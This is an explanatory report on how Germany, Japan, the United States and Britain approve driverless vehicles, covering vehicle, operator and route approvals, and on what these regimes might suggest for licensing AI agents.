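# How Countries Approve Driverless Vehicles, and What This Suggests for Licensing AI Agents

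## What is a driverless vehicle permit, and why compare it with a permit for AI agents?

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does all the driving on at least part of a journey, with no person inside ready to take over. Robotaxis and small shuttle buses already run this way on public roads. The company Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

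A driverless vehicle permit is the official permission a vehicle needs before it may drive itself among other road users. Germany, Japan, Britain and several US states have written rules for granting one. In practice, the permit is often a set of separate approvals that different authorities give for different reasons.

### The six levels, and where the driver drops out

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving automation into six levels, and a briefing from the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), describes each in terms of what is left for the driver:

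- Level 0: the driver does everything.
- Level 1: the system helps with either steering or speed, as cruise control does.
- Level 2: the system handles both for a time, but the driver must watch the road throughout.
- Level 3: the system drives in certain situations and the driver may look away, but must take over when the system calls, usually with a few seconds' notice.
- Level 4: the system drives only within set limits, recognises when it reaches them, and can always bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself.
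- Level 5: the system drives wherever and whenever a competent person could.

The robotaxis now in service are level 4 because they work only in certain places and conditions, though people often give the robotaxi as an example of level 5.

A level describes the feature that is switched on, so one car can drive at level 2 on one road and level 3 on another. It also describes the role the design gives the person, whatever the person is actually doing. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver.

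This is why traffic law could cover levels 1 and 2 without much trouble. Japan's Road Traffic Act, for example, states the rules of the road as duties of drivers. Article 70 requires "the driver of a vehicle" to work the steering wheel and brakes properly and to keep to a speed that endangers nobody, and at levels 1 and 2 there is still such a driver. For level 3, the legislature only loosened these duties, as the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa Partners explains in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). The driver may now make calls or watch a video while the system drives, but may not drink alcohol or move the seat out of reach of the controls.

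At level 4, there may be nobody to hold the duties. Japan responded by changing its definition of driving. The Act now calls running a level 4 vehicle without a driver, under a police permit, "specified automated operation" and excludes it from "driving". Rules for drivers then apply to no one, so the legislature has to write new rules for somebody else. German law created a new role for this purpose, the technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch off the vehicle's autonomous function or release a manoeuvre from outside the vehicle.

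The main steps came in this order:

- April 2018: California's first rules for vehicles without a driver take effect, four years after its rules for testing with one.
- July 2021: Germany's Autonomous Driving Act comes into force, as the Library of Congress, in *Germany* (2021), reports.
- April 2023: Japan's level 4 amendments to the Road Traffic Act take effect.
- May 2024: Britain's Automated Vehicles Act becomes law, with full operation planned for the second half of 2027.
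- April 2026: California adopts a broad revision of its rules, which the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises.
- May 2026: Britain's first permit rules for driverless passenger services take effect, three weeks after Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, announced them to Parliament.

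Passing a law early has not always brought automated vehicles onto the road early. Germany was among the first countries to legislate for level 4, but its parliament's research service found in May 2026 that neither level 3 nor level 4 systems had arrived there in significant numbers.

### A shuttle caught in fog

An invented example helps to distinguish terms that recur in all of these regimes. A small shuttle runs between a railway station and a hospital. Its maker designed the software for town streets, speeds up to 40 km/h and visibility of at least 100 metres. Those conditions are its operational design domain. The authorities have approved the shuttle for one three-kilometre route, which is its approved operating area.

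One morning fog cuts visibility to 50 metres. The shuttle is still on its approved route, but it has left its design domain. It pulls into a bus bay, stops and switches on its hazard lights. This safe state is called the minimal risk condition, and the vehicle must be able to reach it by itself when it cannot go on. The German statute defines it similarly, as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.

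Now suppose the weather is clear and a burst water main closes part of the route. The next street is within the design domain because the software can handle it. But no authority has approved that street, so the shuttle has to stop again, this time for a purely legal reason. German law requires the vehicle to enter the minimal risk condition in both cases, and also when a technical fault impairs the driving or the radio link to the technical supervisor fails.

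The German testing company TÜV SÜD makes the same distinction in *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2025). It gives urban traffic in central Europe as an example of a design domain and a specific route as an example of an operating area. The British government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), instead uses one term, "operational design domain", for both places, such as a list of streets or a town, and conditions, such as "not in snow".

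The word "minimal" in the third term matters because a stopped vehicle can still be in the way. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority told the state about unplanned stops that had blocked traffic lanes, some for minutes and some for hours.

### Design, organisation, place

A state can control driverless vehicles by approving the design of the vehicle, the organisation that runs it, or the place or service in which it runs. Most of the regimes combine these in different proportions.

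Countries regulate vehicle designs in two main ways. Germany and Britain use type approval, in which an authority certifies a design before sale and the maker may then sell every vehicle of that design. The US federal government relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards and the regulator checks afterwards. A new design can therefore reach American roads without prior federal approval.

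An operating permit allows a named company to run driverless vehicles. It depends on things that inspecting the vehicle would not reveal, such as how the company trains its staff or responds when a vehicle gets stuck. California, which has no power to type-approve cars, controls driverless vehicles mainly through such permits. Britain's Act creates a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", which must detect and deal with problems on journeys where nobody aboard is responsible for the driving.

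Approval of the place or service takes local conditions into account. In Germany a federal authority approves the vehicle and a state authority approves the operating area. In Britain a driverless service that resembles a taxi service needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. In California robotaxis have a second regulator, the state's Public Utilities Commission. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the 2026 revision did not change the commission's requirements.

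Japan's first level 4 service needed two separate approvals. METI, the Japanese economy ministry, reported that the vehicle for the town of Eiheiji won approval under one statute on 30 March 2023. Permission to operate it followed under another statute on 11 May, and the service opened on 21 May. Separating the approvals lets an authority restrict a careless operator without rejecting a sound vehicle design.

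### What the driver used to do for the law

Much of road law depends on having a person in the vehicle whom the state can examine, instruct and punish. No regime lists the driver's legal jobs, but there are at least six, and someone or something else must take on each of them when there is no driver.

1. Holding a licence. The licence is the state's evidence that someone can drive, and the state can take it away. Japan requires training for the person who supervises a driverless vehicle, but no driving licence, since that person is not driving. Britain's Act provides for something close to a driving test for the vehicle itself.
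2. Obeying the traffic rules. German law requires that the vehicle can do this on its own, and that it stops if it could continue only by breaking them. Rules that a machine cannot follow, such as wearing a seat belt, stay with the people aboard.
3. Being fined. A police officer in California can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer for a traffic violation. Whether this deters anyone is uncertain. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, though he saw some merit in the view that keeping score is enough.
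4. Being sued. In Germany the courts presume that the driver was at fault, and the driver has to prove otherwise. With no driver there is nobody for the presumption to fall on, and an injured person must look to the vehicle's registered keeper, the supervisor or the maker.
5. Stopping to help. After a crash a driver has to stop, help the injured and report what happened. In Japan the duty to report passes to the supervisor. In California the company must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.
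6. Giving evidence. A driver can tell the police what he or she saw. German law puts stored data in the place of this testimony, and obliges the keeper to save the vehicle's position and speed, the weather, the state of the software and any commands sent from outside.

A human driver did all six jobs, so nobody had to ask whether they belonged together. Without a driver, legislators have to divide the jobs among a maker, an operator, a supervisor, a keeper and an insurer. The four regimes divide them quite differently, and we can use the list of six jobs to compare them.

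### AI agents and the search for a precedent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step direction. It usually consists of a general-purpose AI model and "scaffolding", the surrounding software that supplies memory and access to tools. A simple chatbot answers a prompt once, and the user decides what to do with the answer. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), an agent instead breaks the goal into smaller ones, picks a tool such as web search or code execution, checks the result, and repeats this until the task is done. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the user sets the goal and the agent decides how to reach it.

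One example is the consumer agent, which deals with online platforms for its user. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a draft US bill would have such agents enter a platform through a separate "door", where their access can be revoked, and would require them to follow the user's instructions and keep auditable records. Another example is the agent that runs a business. In an article on a proposed legal entity for AI agents, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), a company founder and Delaware's Secretary of State, discuss software that makes contracts and pays suppliers on its own.

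People look to driverless vehicles as a precedent for AI agents because both are software that acts among strangers without a person approving each step. Those strangers, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi or a supplier receiving an order from an agent, never agreed to deal with the software. Driverless vehicles raised this problem first, and several legislatures have already had to decide who is responsible for what the software does.

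The most developed version of this argument concerns responsibility. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, starts from British vehicle law. Under that law, once a vehicle drives itself, the company behind the system is responsible for the driving instead of the person in the car. The reasoning is that liability should follow control. If so, an agent's developer should bear more liability as the user's control shrinks.

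Other writers have borrowed different parts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE levels to agents, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, much as an SAE level applies to a feature rather than to the car. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) applies the operational design domain to AI, and a proposal in AI Frontiers would give agents identifiers that work like licence plates. Most of these proposals cover a single mechanism, and a mechanism that works on the road may depend on others used with it.

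The analogy is contested. Reed and colleagues find the rules for self-driving vehicles so specific to that activity that it is hard to draw general conclusions from them, whereas agents are a general-purpose technology. Interface argues for the parallel but accepts that vehicles, unlike agents, have a physical body, and that their scope is narrower.

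## Who approves a driverless vehicle in Germany and Japan?

Germany and Japan both divide the decision between a national authority, which judges the vehicle, and a more local one, which judges where and how it will run. The invented hospital shuttle that stopped in the fog will illustrate the German procedure, and the electric carts of Eiheiji, a real case, will illustrate the Japanese one.

The German rules are in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act, which parliament added in 2021, and in an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), or AFGBV. The Act lists what a level 4 vehicle must be able to do and who has which duties, and the ordinance sets out the procedure. When the 2021 amendment passed, the transport ministry, BMV, wrote that operators would no longer need individual exemptions or a safety driver on board. It also called the amendment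 an interim solution until international rules exist.

### Germany, step one: the vehicle

The shuttle's maker applies to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the Federal Motor Transport Authority, for a *Betriebserlaubnis*. The word literally means "operating permit", but the document concerns the vehicle, not the company that will run it. KBA's English page, *Automated / Fully Automated Driving*, lists it as a national type approval.

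The maker has to declare that the shuttle meets the technical requirements in the ordinance's first annex, and that it will still meet them when its parts have aged and worn. The maker also declares that it has checked the safety of the driving function, and then hands over:

- the operating manual;
- a functional safety concept, which rests on an analysis of the hazards;
- an IT security concept;
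- a description of what the vehicle does and how;
- a catalogue of test scenarios;
- evidence that the vehicle can cope with conditions that may occur on its roads but that no test can reproduce.

KBA examines these papers and can ask for more. For IT security, it also checks, at least by sampling, whether the vehicle has the security measures described in the papers. The maker must lend it a vehicle for this free of charge. The Federal Office for Information Security helps review the security concept. Data protection is handled by the data protection authority responsible for the maker, not by KBA.

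KBA may have outside experts, such as a technical service (a testing organisation recognised for this work), do much of the examining, but it makes the decision itself. It grants approval if the documents and the vehicle meet the requirements and running the vehicle would neither disrupt traffic nor endanger people. It can add conditions at any time afterwards. The maker may not sell the shuttle without this approval.

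An approval from another country in the European Economic Area can replace KBA's if KBA finds that the foreign authority tested to an equivalent standard. The foreign approval must also describe the "abstract" operating area, meaning the kind of surroundings in which the vehicle can drive by itself. At this first step, KBA can conclude that the shuttle copes with town streets at up to 40 km/h, but it has not yet considered the specific three-kilometre route between the railway station and the hospital.

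### Germany, step two: the route

The second step has a different applicant, the keeper, which in this example is the town's transport company. The keeper draws the operating area and asks the authority responsible under state law to approve it. Each of the 16 federal states chooses its own authority for this. If the area includes federally administered motorways, the federal motorway company decides on those. If the area crosses a state border, the authority on each side decides for its own part after hearing the other's views.

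The application contains a digital map of the area and describes the service's purpose and how it will run. The company must prove that the technical supervisor can switch off the driving function or approve a manoeuvre at any time and anywhere in the area. An application could therefore fail because a stretch of road has no radio reception, even if the shuttle drives well.

The company also attaches KBA's approval and declares that it has the staff and facilities the ordinance demands. For the technical supervisor and the people responsible for maintenance, it submits certificates of good conduct and extracts from the driving licence register. German law has no separate permit for the operator, so the state examines the organisation at this stage and rejects a company with unsuitable staff even if its vehicle is approved.

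The authority then decides whether the area is suitable, which depends on four findings:

1. According to KBA's approval, the vehicle can handle the driving in this area by itself.
2. The roads along the route meet the technical requirements stated in that approval.
3. The service would not disrupt traffic, or endanger people considerably beyond the usual risk of traffic in that place.
4. No other public interest, such as protection from noise and fumes, stands in the way.

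The first two apply KBA's technical findings to actual streets. The state authority checks whether the route contains anything that KBA's approval does not cover, such as a road where the shuttle would have to drive at 60 km/h. It does not examine the shuttle's software again. It can commission an expert to assess the area, or require the company to pay for an expert opinion.

The Act does not specify the size or form of an operating area. According to the parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the legislature wanted to allow many kinds. The BMV's list includes buses on a fixed route, trips between two distribution centres, and cars that park themselves. To keep the states' decisions consistent, the ministry published an assessment guide in February 2024 with criteria for approving areas, but it is only a recommendation.

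The authority must decide *im Benehmen* with the municipality concerned, which in German administrative law means that it must consult the municipality but does not need its consent. The authority can also ban passengers and goods for an initial period, so the shuttle might run empty for its first weeks. One approval can cover several identical shuttles. Approval does not entitle the company to an unchanged road, so if the town later rebuilds a junction, the company cannot insist on keeping the old one.

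### Germany, step three: registration

The shuttle now needs number plates. To issue them, the registration office requires KBA's approval, the approval of the operating area and proof of liability insurance. It records both approvals in the registration certificate, including who approved the area and when. A new keeper must present an area approval to have the vehicle transferred, so a buyer in another town could not simply put the shuttle into service there. A keeper who loses the area approval must take the vehicle out of service without delay.

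The ordinance requires the three offices involved to inform one another. The registration office reports each registration to the state authority that approved the area, and the state authority reports each area approval to KBA. If KBA revokes the vehicle's approval, it tells the state authority, which must then revoke the area approval as well.

The shuttle may now drive, but to carry paying passengers, its operator generally also needs a licence under the Passenger Transport Act, just as it would for a vehicle with a driver. The licence depends on the type of service, such as a scheduled bus, a taxi or shared rides on demand, and the licensing authority mainly checks whether the business is reliable, solvent and competent. A company using the same vehicle only to deliver parcels would not need this licence. Robotaxis are already lawful in Germany in principle (Kizilirmak, 2026, *Robotaxis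 in Deutschland*), but a company needs several approvals from different offices before the first paid ride.

### The European route and its ceiling

Instead of a German type approval, the maker can ask KBA for a European one, which is valid throughout the EU. For level 4 vehicles, the European approval is available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year across the EU. That limit still applied in May 2026, according to the parliament's research service. In exchange, makers are exempt from some of the usual requirements.

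A 2022 EU regulation sets the technical rules. They cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area or on a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves in designated car parks.

In 2022, a member of the European Parliament asked why the EU allowed driverless vehicles only in small series. The European Commission answered that driving safely without a driver was still technically hard, and that makers had so far tested only a few prototypes, under their own supervision. It said small series would let regulators learn from the first commercial vehicles, and that it planned to develop rules for larger series by July 2024. Almost two years after that date, the limit still applied. It doesn't affect a town with five shuttles, but a company planning robotaxi fleets in many European cities would soon reach it.

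A European approval replaces only step one. The EU rules let each member state decide where such vehicles may run, so the shuttle would still need a German authority to approve its route.

### Test permits

A vehicle still in development cannot meet all these requirements, so section 1i of the Act provides for a test permit. KBA alone grants this permit, which does not require an approved operating area and can be valid for the whole country.

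The developer must add the automated functions to a vehicle design that already has an ordinary approval. The keeper submits a development concept describing the changes to the vehicle and the functions to be tested, and agrees to supply technical data from the trial. For level 4 functions, a technical supervisor must be on site and monitor the vehicle constantly, and someone on site must be able to override the system. In practice this usually means a safety driver. KBA can then exempt the vehicle from the Act's technical requirements for level 4 and from most of the ordinance.

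The permit normally runs for up to four years. KBA must extend it by two years at a time as long as the conditions are still met and nothing in the trial so far gives a reason to refuse. A project can therefore remain a test for many years. *9 Jahre Testmodus* (Kellerhoff, 2026) reports that German public transport companies have been trying out self-driving buses for nine years. The industry association Bitkom complained in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the step from testing to regular operation had stalled.

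The latest change to the ordinance, in May 2026, did little about this. The transport committee's report, Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026), shows that the change altered only the section on test permits and left the three steps to regular operation as they were. It simplified the wording on what counts as testing and rewrote the list of rules from which KBA may grant exemptions. In November 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, called for larger model regions to speed up the transition.

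### A rehearsal in Berlin

By then, experts had hardly practised one part of step two, the drive on real roads to check whether a vehicle can cope with a particular area. KBA, the state of Baden-Württemberg and several industry associations had simulated an area approval on paper, but they left out the drive because they had no vehicle. TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV testing companies, set out to practise the drive and described its plan in a letter of April 2026, *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung* (2026).

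The participants acted out an application. The Technical University of Munich played the keeper, with its research vehicle Edgar, which had a nationwide test permit. The Berlin Senate's administration was to play the approving authority, and TÜV companies the experts. The hypothetical operating area ran from the federal transport ministry to a conference venue across the city. At the end of April the team was to map the route and fit measuring equipment to the vehicle. The team then had about six weeks to work out how to grade each driving task.

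In June, Edgar drove the route three times. Three TÜV teams went along and assessed its driving independently of one another, using tasks from the federal assessment guide. According to the trade outlet All About Industries, the association concluded that the method was practical, that the measuring equipment could be added to an inspection with reasonable effort, and that Edgar had driven safely and reliably.

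The rehearsal is decent evidence that experts can carry out such a check in city traffic, but much weaker evidence that the check would catch an unsafe vehicle, since it involved one vehicle on one route and the vehicle did well. A more informative trial would include a vehicle with known faults. The published account gives no figures on how far the three teams agreed, which would also help in judging the check. The association's members would be paid to carry out these checks, so it has a financial interest in them.

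The organisers left out the technical supervisor because, under Edgar's test permit, a safety driver filled that role. Edgar could not have obtained a real approval, because it has no system that would let someone outside the vehicle monitor it and intervene.

The association's president, Dirk Stenkamp, said a vehicle with a type approval needs a further check because traffic light sequences, signals and traffic management differ from city to city. He said experts therefore have to test a system for the place where it will run.

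### Japan: first the ministry, then the police

Japan splits approval between two statutes that long predate driverless vehicles. The transport ministry administers the Road Transport Vehicle Act, which sets rules for how vehicles are built and equipped. The police enforce the Road Traffic Act, which governs how people behave on the road. When level 4 became possible, the legislature amended both. It added automated driving systems to the list of equipment, such as brakes and steering, that must meet the ministry's safety standards, and it added a permit for specified automated operation to the Road Traffic Act.

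In Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture, the vehicles are small electric carts that follow a guide wire in the ground. The ministry approved their automated system in March 2023.

Such an approval sets what Japanese law calls driving environment conditions, which make the system's operational design domain legally binding. The Eiheiji carts may drive at up to 12 km/h along about two kilometres of a path on a former railway line. They may not run at night, in thick fog, or in rain or snow so heavy that the sensors could miss a pedestrian. The Japanese ministry had thus already considered a particular path, whereas KBA's approval describes only a type of surroundings. The ministry could hardly have avoided this, because the system depends on a wire in the ground.

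The second decision belongs to the prefectural public safety commission, a board of citizens that oversees the prefecture's police. The operator submits an operating plan, which names the vehicle, the route, and the days and hours of service. The plan also sets out the staff and equipment for supervising the vehicle and for responding to an accident. The commission has to be satisfied on five points:

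1. The vehicle is capable of specified automated operation.
2. The plan stays within the conditions the ministry has set.
3. The operator can be expected to carry out its duties, including supervision and the response to accidents.
4. The service will not seriously hinder other traffic.
5. The service carries people or goods, and it benefits local residents.

The commission must consult the transport minister on the first two points, so it does not have to judge the engineering alone. On the fifth, it must consult the mayor of every municipality on the route. In Eiheiji, this second step was completed six weeks after the ministry's approval. As in Germany, a service that charges a fare also falls under a separate statute on passenger transport.

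The fifth point has no equivalent among the German tests. A German authority gives the keeper approval if the service does not conflict with any public interest and meets the other conditions. A Japanese commission must also find that the service will make residents better off. This requirement suits a small town that is losing its bus drivers, but it fits privately owned cars poorly, because driving an owner home does not obviously benefit the neighbours. The German rules at least allow for private cars in the case of automated parking.

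### Why two authorities?

The technical judgement is expensive because it takes engineers, laboratories and access to the maker's documents. It should also be the same everywhere, since the shuttle's braking software does not change when the shuttle moves to another town. If each of Germany's 16 states or Japan's 47 prefectures repeated the examination, makers would pay for it many times over and might get contradictory answers. A national authority also oversees every vehicle of a design, so it is better placed to notice a fault common to all of them.

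Other facts are known only locally. A tree may hide a traffic light in summer, or several hundred children may cross the road at one o'clock when school ends. The town's traffic department already knows this, but an engineer in a federal office has no good way of finding it out. The local authority also has to deal with the consequences if a vehicle blocks the road to the hospital.

In Germany the division has been contested from the start. The Bundesregierung's original bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, presented limited areas as a first stage towards regular operation. The Bundesrat found it unclear which authority would approve these areas. Papers of the Deutscher Bundestag from 2021 show that it proposed deleting the words that gave the decision to the authority competent under state law, but the words stayed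 in.

KBA's president, Richard Damm, has since raised the same objection from the federal side. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2026, he proposed a uniform national rule for approving operating areas. Parliament could adopt one without handing the decision to KBA, by making the criteria of the 2024 guide binding and still letting the states apply them. That would keep the local knowledge and remove some of the differences between states, but it would not reduce the number of applications. A company that wanted to run the same shuttle in ten towns would still need approval for ten areas, possibly from ten different authorities.

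## Who approves a driverless vehicle in the United States and Britain?

In Germany and Japan, a national authority examines the vehicle before anyone may use it, and a more local authority decides where it may run. The United States also splits the work between two levels of government, but the national regulator normally doesn't examine vehicles in advance, so whether any official examines a robotaxi before it carries passengers depends on the state. In Britain, one minister makes nearly the whole decision, but local authorities can veto passenger services.

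### The federal half of the American system

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the US Department of Transportation, writes the federal safety standards for vehicles, which cover such things as brakes, lamps and the protection of occupants in a crash. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls afterwards. The states license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law. The department published a new strategy for automated vehicles in September 2026. According to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, the strategy leaves this division of responsibilities unchanged.

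The ability to drive used to belong to a person, so states regulated it, and no federal standard tests it. A company can therefore take a car that already meets the federal standards and add sensors and software without first proving to NHTSA that the software can drive. For nearly a decade NHTSA has encouraged developers to submit their own safety assessments, but Covington notes that the agency neither approves nor comments on them.

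NHTSA does decide in advance whether to allow a vehicle that departs from a standard. Many standards are written for vehicles with human drivers, so a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals fails several of them. Its maker has to apply for an exemption. In July 2026, the robotaxi company Zoox became the first to obtain one for commercial use. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The maker of the invented hospital shuttle would also need an exemption if the shuttle had no steering wheel. In September, NHTSA was still considering an exemption for a real driverless shuttle.

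The exemption concerns only the vehicle. Zoox still needs whatever permission each state requires before it can run a service there.

NHTSA is reducing the number of designs that need exemptions. In June 2026 it dropped the requirement for a foot-operated brake in automated vehicles, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, and it is revising about ten other standards. It also plans to set the first federal safety standards for how competently an automated vehicle drives, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

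That standard is probably years away. NHTSA is only preparing an advance notice, which invites comments before the agency makes a formal proposal. It is also paying for a three-year, $5 million project with an affiliate of SAE International to develop performance standards. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that this project should not replace binding rules made through the usual procedure. A binding standard would still not create a German-style approval, because manufacturers would certify their own vehicles under current law.

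### California: three permits, then the fare

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges what the federal regulator does not. The applicant is the "manufacturer", a term that in California also covers a company that fits its driving system to a car somebody else built. Waymo is a manufacturer in this sense. Under the rules of 28 April 2026, it has to go through three stages in a fixed order, with a separate permit for each:

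1. **Testing with a safety driver.** A test driver sits in the vehicle and can take over.
2. **Driverless testing.** The same system drives on public roads with no test driver aboard.
3. **Deployment.** The company may use the vehicle commercially.

The company must drive a minimum number of miles in each testing stage before it can move to the next. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. And it must show it could pay damages through insurance, its own funds or a surety bond.

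The DMV has considerable discretion in judging applications. According to Covington, the department "shall approve" a testing application that is sufficient and meets the requirements, but the department decides what is sufficient. Before it grants a deployment permit, it must notify the public and be satisfied that the company has done enough testing to show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The rules do not define "unreasonable". The DMV plans to assess the substance of each safety case and may bring in outside experts, much as KBA does in Germany.

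This makes the Californian deployment permit the closest American equivalent of a vehicle approval, although it is formally a permit for a company. The fixed order is stricter than the German procedure, where a test permit is not a formal step towards regular approval. It also has the practical advantage that the driverless stage, which puts other road users at more risk, begins only after the DMV has records from the stage in which a person could still intervene.

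The 2026 revision extended the same approval process to heavier vehicles. Companies may now apply to test and deploy driverless trucks, and the California DMV also allows public bodies and universities to run automated transit vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds (about 6.4 tonnes). A Californian town could therefore seek permission for a small hospital shuttle. The Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, has sued over the trucks, alleging that the DMV failed to properly analyse the economic costs and the harm to people. A union could hardly bring this kind of challenge in a state that does not decide whether to approve driverless vehicles.

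To charge passengers for rides, a company with a deployment permit must also get a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates limousine firms and ride-hailing companies such as Uber. Under rules the commission adopted in 2020, a robotaxi company must first hold the matching DMV permit and then submit a passenger safety plan. The plan must cover problems that a driver would otherwise handle, such as one passenger feeling threatened by another.

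Neither permit requires a city's consent. In August 2023, the commission voted three to one, over the objections of city officials, to let Waymo and its then rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

### Texas: a signed statement

Until 2025, Texas required no permit for driverless vehicles, and its law treated the automated driving system as licensed to drive. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* deleted that provision and required companies to get authorisation before carrying goods or passengers commercially with no human driver in the vehicle. Private owners and companies that keep a driver aboard do not need authorisation.

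The applicant gives the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles its contact details and a description of its vehicles. It also submits a written statement, from itself or the manufacturer, that each vehicle:

- can comply with traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- has a driving system that complies with federal law, including the safety standards;
- can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails;
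- has a Texas registration and title;
- carries the insurance that the law requires.

Finally, the applicant certifies that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police agency, a plan for emergency crews. The plan explains how to reach a support specialist at the company, how to tow the vehicle, and how to tell whether the software is driving. In February 2026, the department's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 such plans from 16 companies, including Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and several truck developers. Filing a plan is only part of the application, so the list does not show which companies hold an authorisation.

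The Texas department "shall approve" an application if it is complete. California's testing rules use the same words, but the Texas department has much less to decide. It checks whether the company has made the required statements. The statute does not require it to see test results or judge whether the statements are true. In effect, Texas applies the federal method of self-certification to driving.

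According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the authorisation costs nothing and does not expire, though the company must report important changes within 30 days. The requirement to hold an authorisation became enforceable on 28 May 2026. Operating driverless vehicles commercially without one is a criminal offence, and each day counts as a separate offence. If a vehicle endangers the public, the department can restrict or withdraw the authorisation, usually after giving the company time to correct the problem.

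Texas cities may not regulate automated vehicles at all, and state agencies may not impose rules that discriminate against these vehicles. A company that offers driverless rides through its own app still needs the ordinary state permit for ride-hailing companies. The statute counts the vehicle as a "driver" under the ride-hailing rules, except where a rule could only apply to a person.

The authorisation gives the state a register of operators, a telephone number for the fire brigade and a permission it can revoke, but little evidence of safety. Having to sign a statement might deter a company that knows the statement is false, but not one that honestly overrates its software. Texas depends on federal recalls and its own later enforcement to catch that mistake, whereas California tries to catch it before deployment.

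Arizona's rules are similarly light. Under a 2021 law, a company files a comparable written statement and a plan for the police before it runs vehicles without a driver.

### Will Congress overrule the states?

A company with vehicles in ten states may face ten sets of rules, and some places do not let it operate without a driver. Washington DC still required a person at the wheel in summer 2026, though a council member had proposed a permit scheme. The industry would prefer one national rule that overrides state law, an approach known as preemption.

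Federal law already preempts, or overrides, states' own standards for vehicle design where a federal standard covers the same point. Covington thinks this could affect two of California's requirements, a voice link for emergency crews and a visible sign that the software is driving. Preempting states' decisions about who may operate driverless vehicles would go much further and would require an act of Congress. Sean Duffy, the Transportation Secretary, asked Congress in July 2026 for a voluntary pilot programme "with preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws".

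The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would override state and local rules that prohibit driverless passenger vehicles. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the bill advanced in February by 12 votes to 11, after its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support. The vote was only at the subcommittee stage, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket.

The other bill is the BUILD America 250 Act, a long-term bill for highways and public transport that a House committee approved in spring. It leaves out the SELF DRIVE Act but contains a framework for driverless trucks, which would let the federal truck safety agency override state laws that it finds stricter than the federal rules. The bill may cover driverless trucks but not cars partly because of how the House divides its work. The transport committee, which wrote the bill, is responsible for how trucks operate, while the energy and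 commerce committee is responsible for car safety (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The long-term highway bill was still pending in Congress in October, according to METRO Magazine (2026). A temporary law, which the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) announced in September, keeps the existing programmes going until 11 December 2026. Neither the long-term bill nor the SELF DRIVE Act appears to have become law by early December, so the states keep their power to decide for now. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. The Eno Center for Transportation judged in the summer that passenger vehicle legislation was unlikely in this session.

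### The design of the British Act

British law no longer relies on the SAE levels. The Department for Transport instead uses the idea of a "user-in-charge", which a note in a Greater London Authority document explains is a person in the vehicle who does not drive while the system is on but must be able to take over when alerted. A journey that needs no such person, such as one by robotaxi or the hospital shuttle, is a "no-user-in-charge" journey.

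The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a national decision about the vehicle, the company behind it and the company that runs it.

The Secretary of State for Transport first decides whether the vehicle passes the self-driving test. To pass, it must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and must be able to do so safely and legally. In law, "autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car that drives perfectly while somebody watches the road, ready to brake, is therefore not travelling autonomously, even if that person is in a control room.

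How safe is safe enough depends on a statement of safety principles, on which the government consulted until September 2026.

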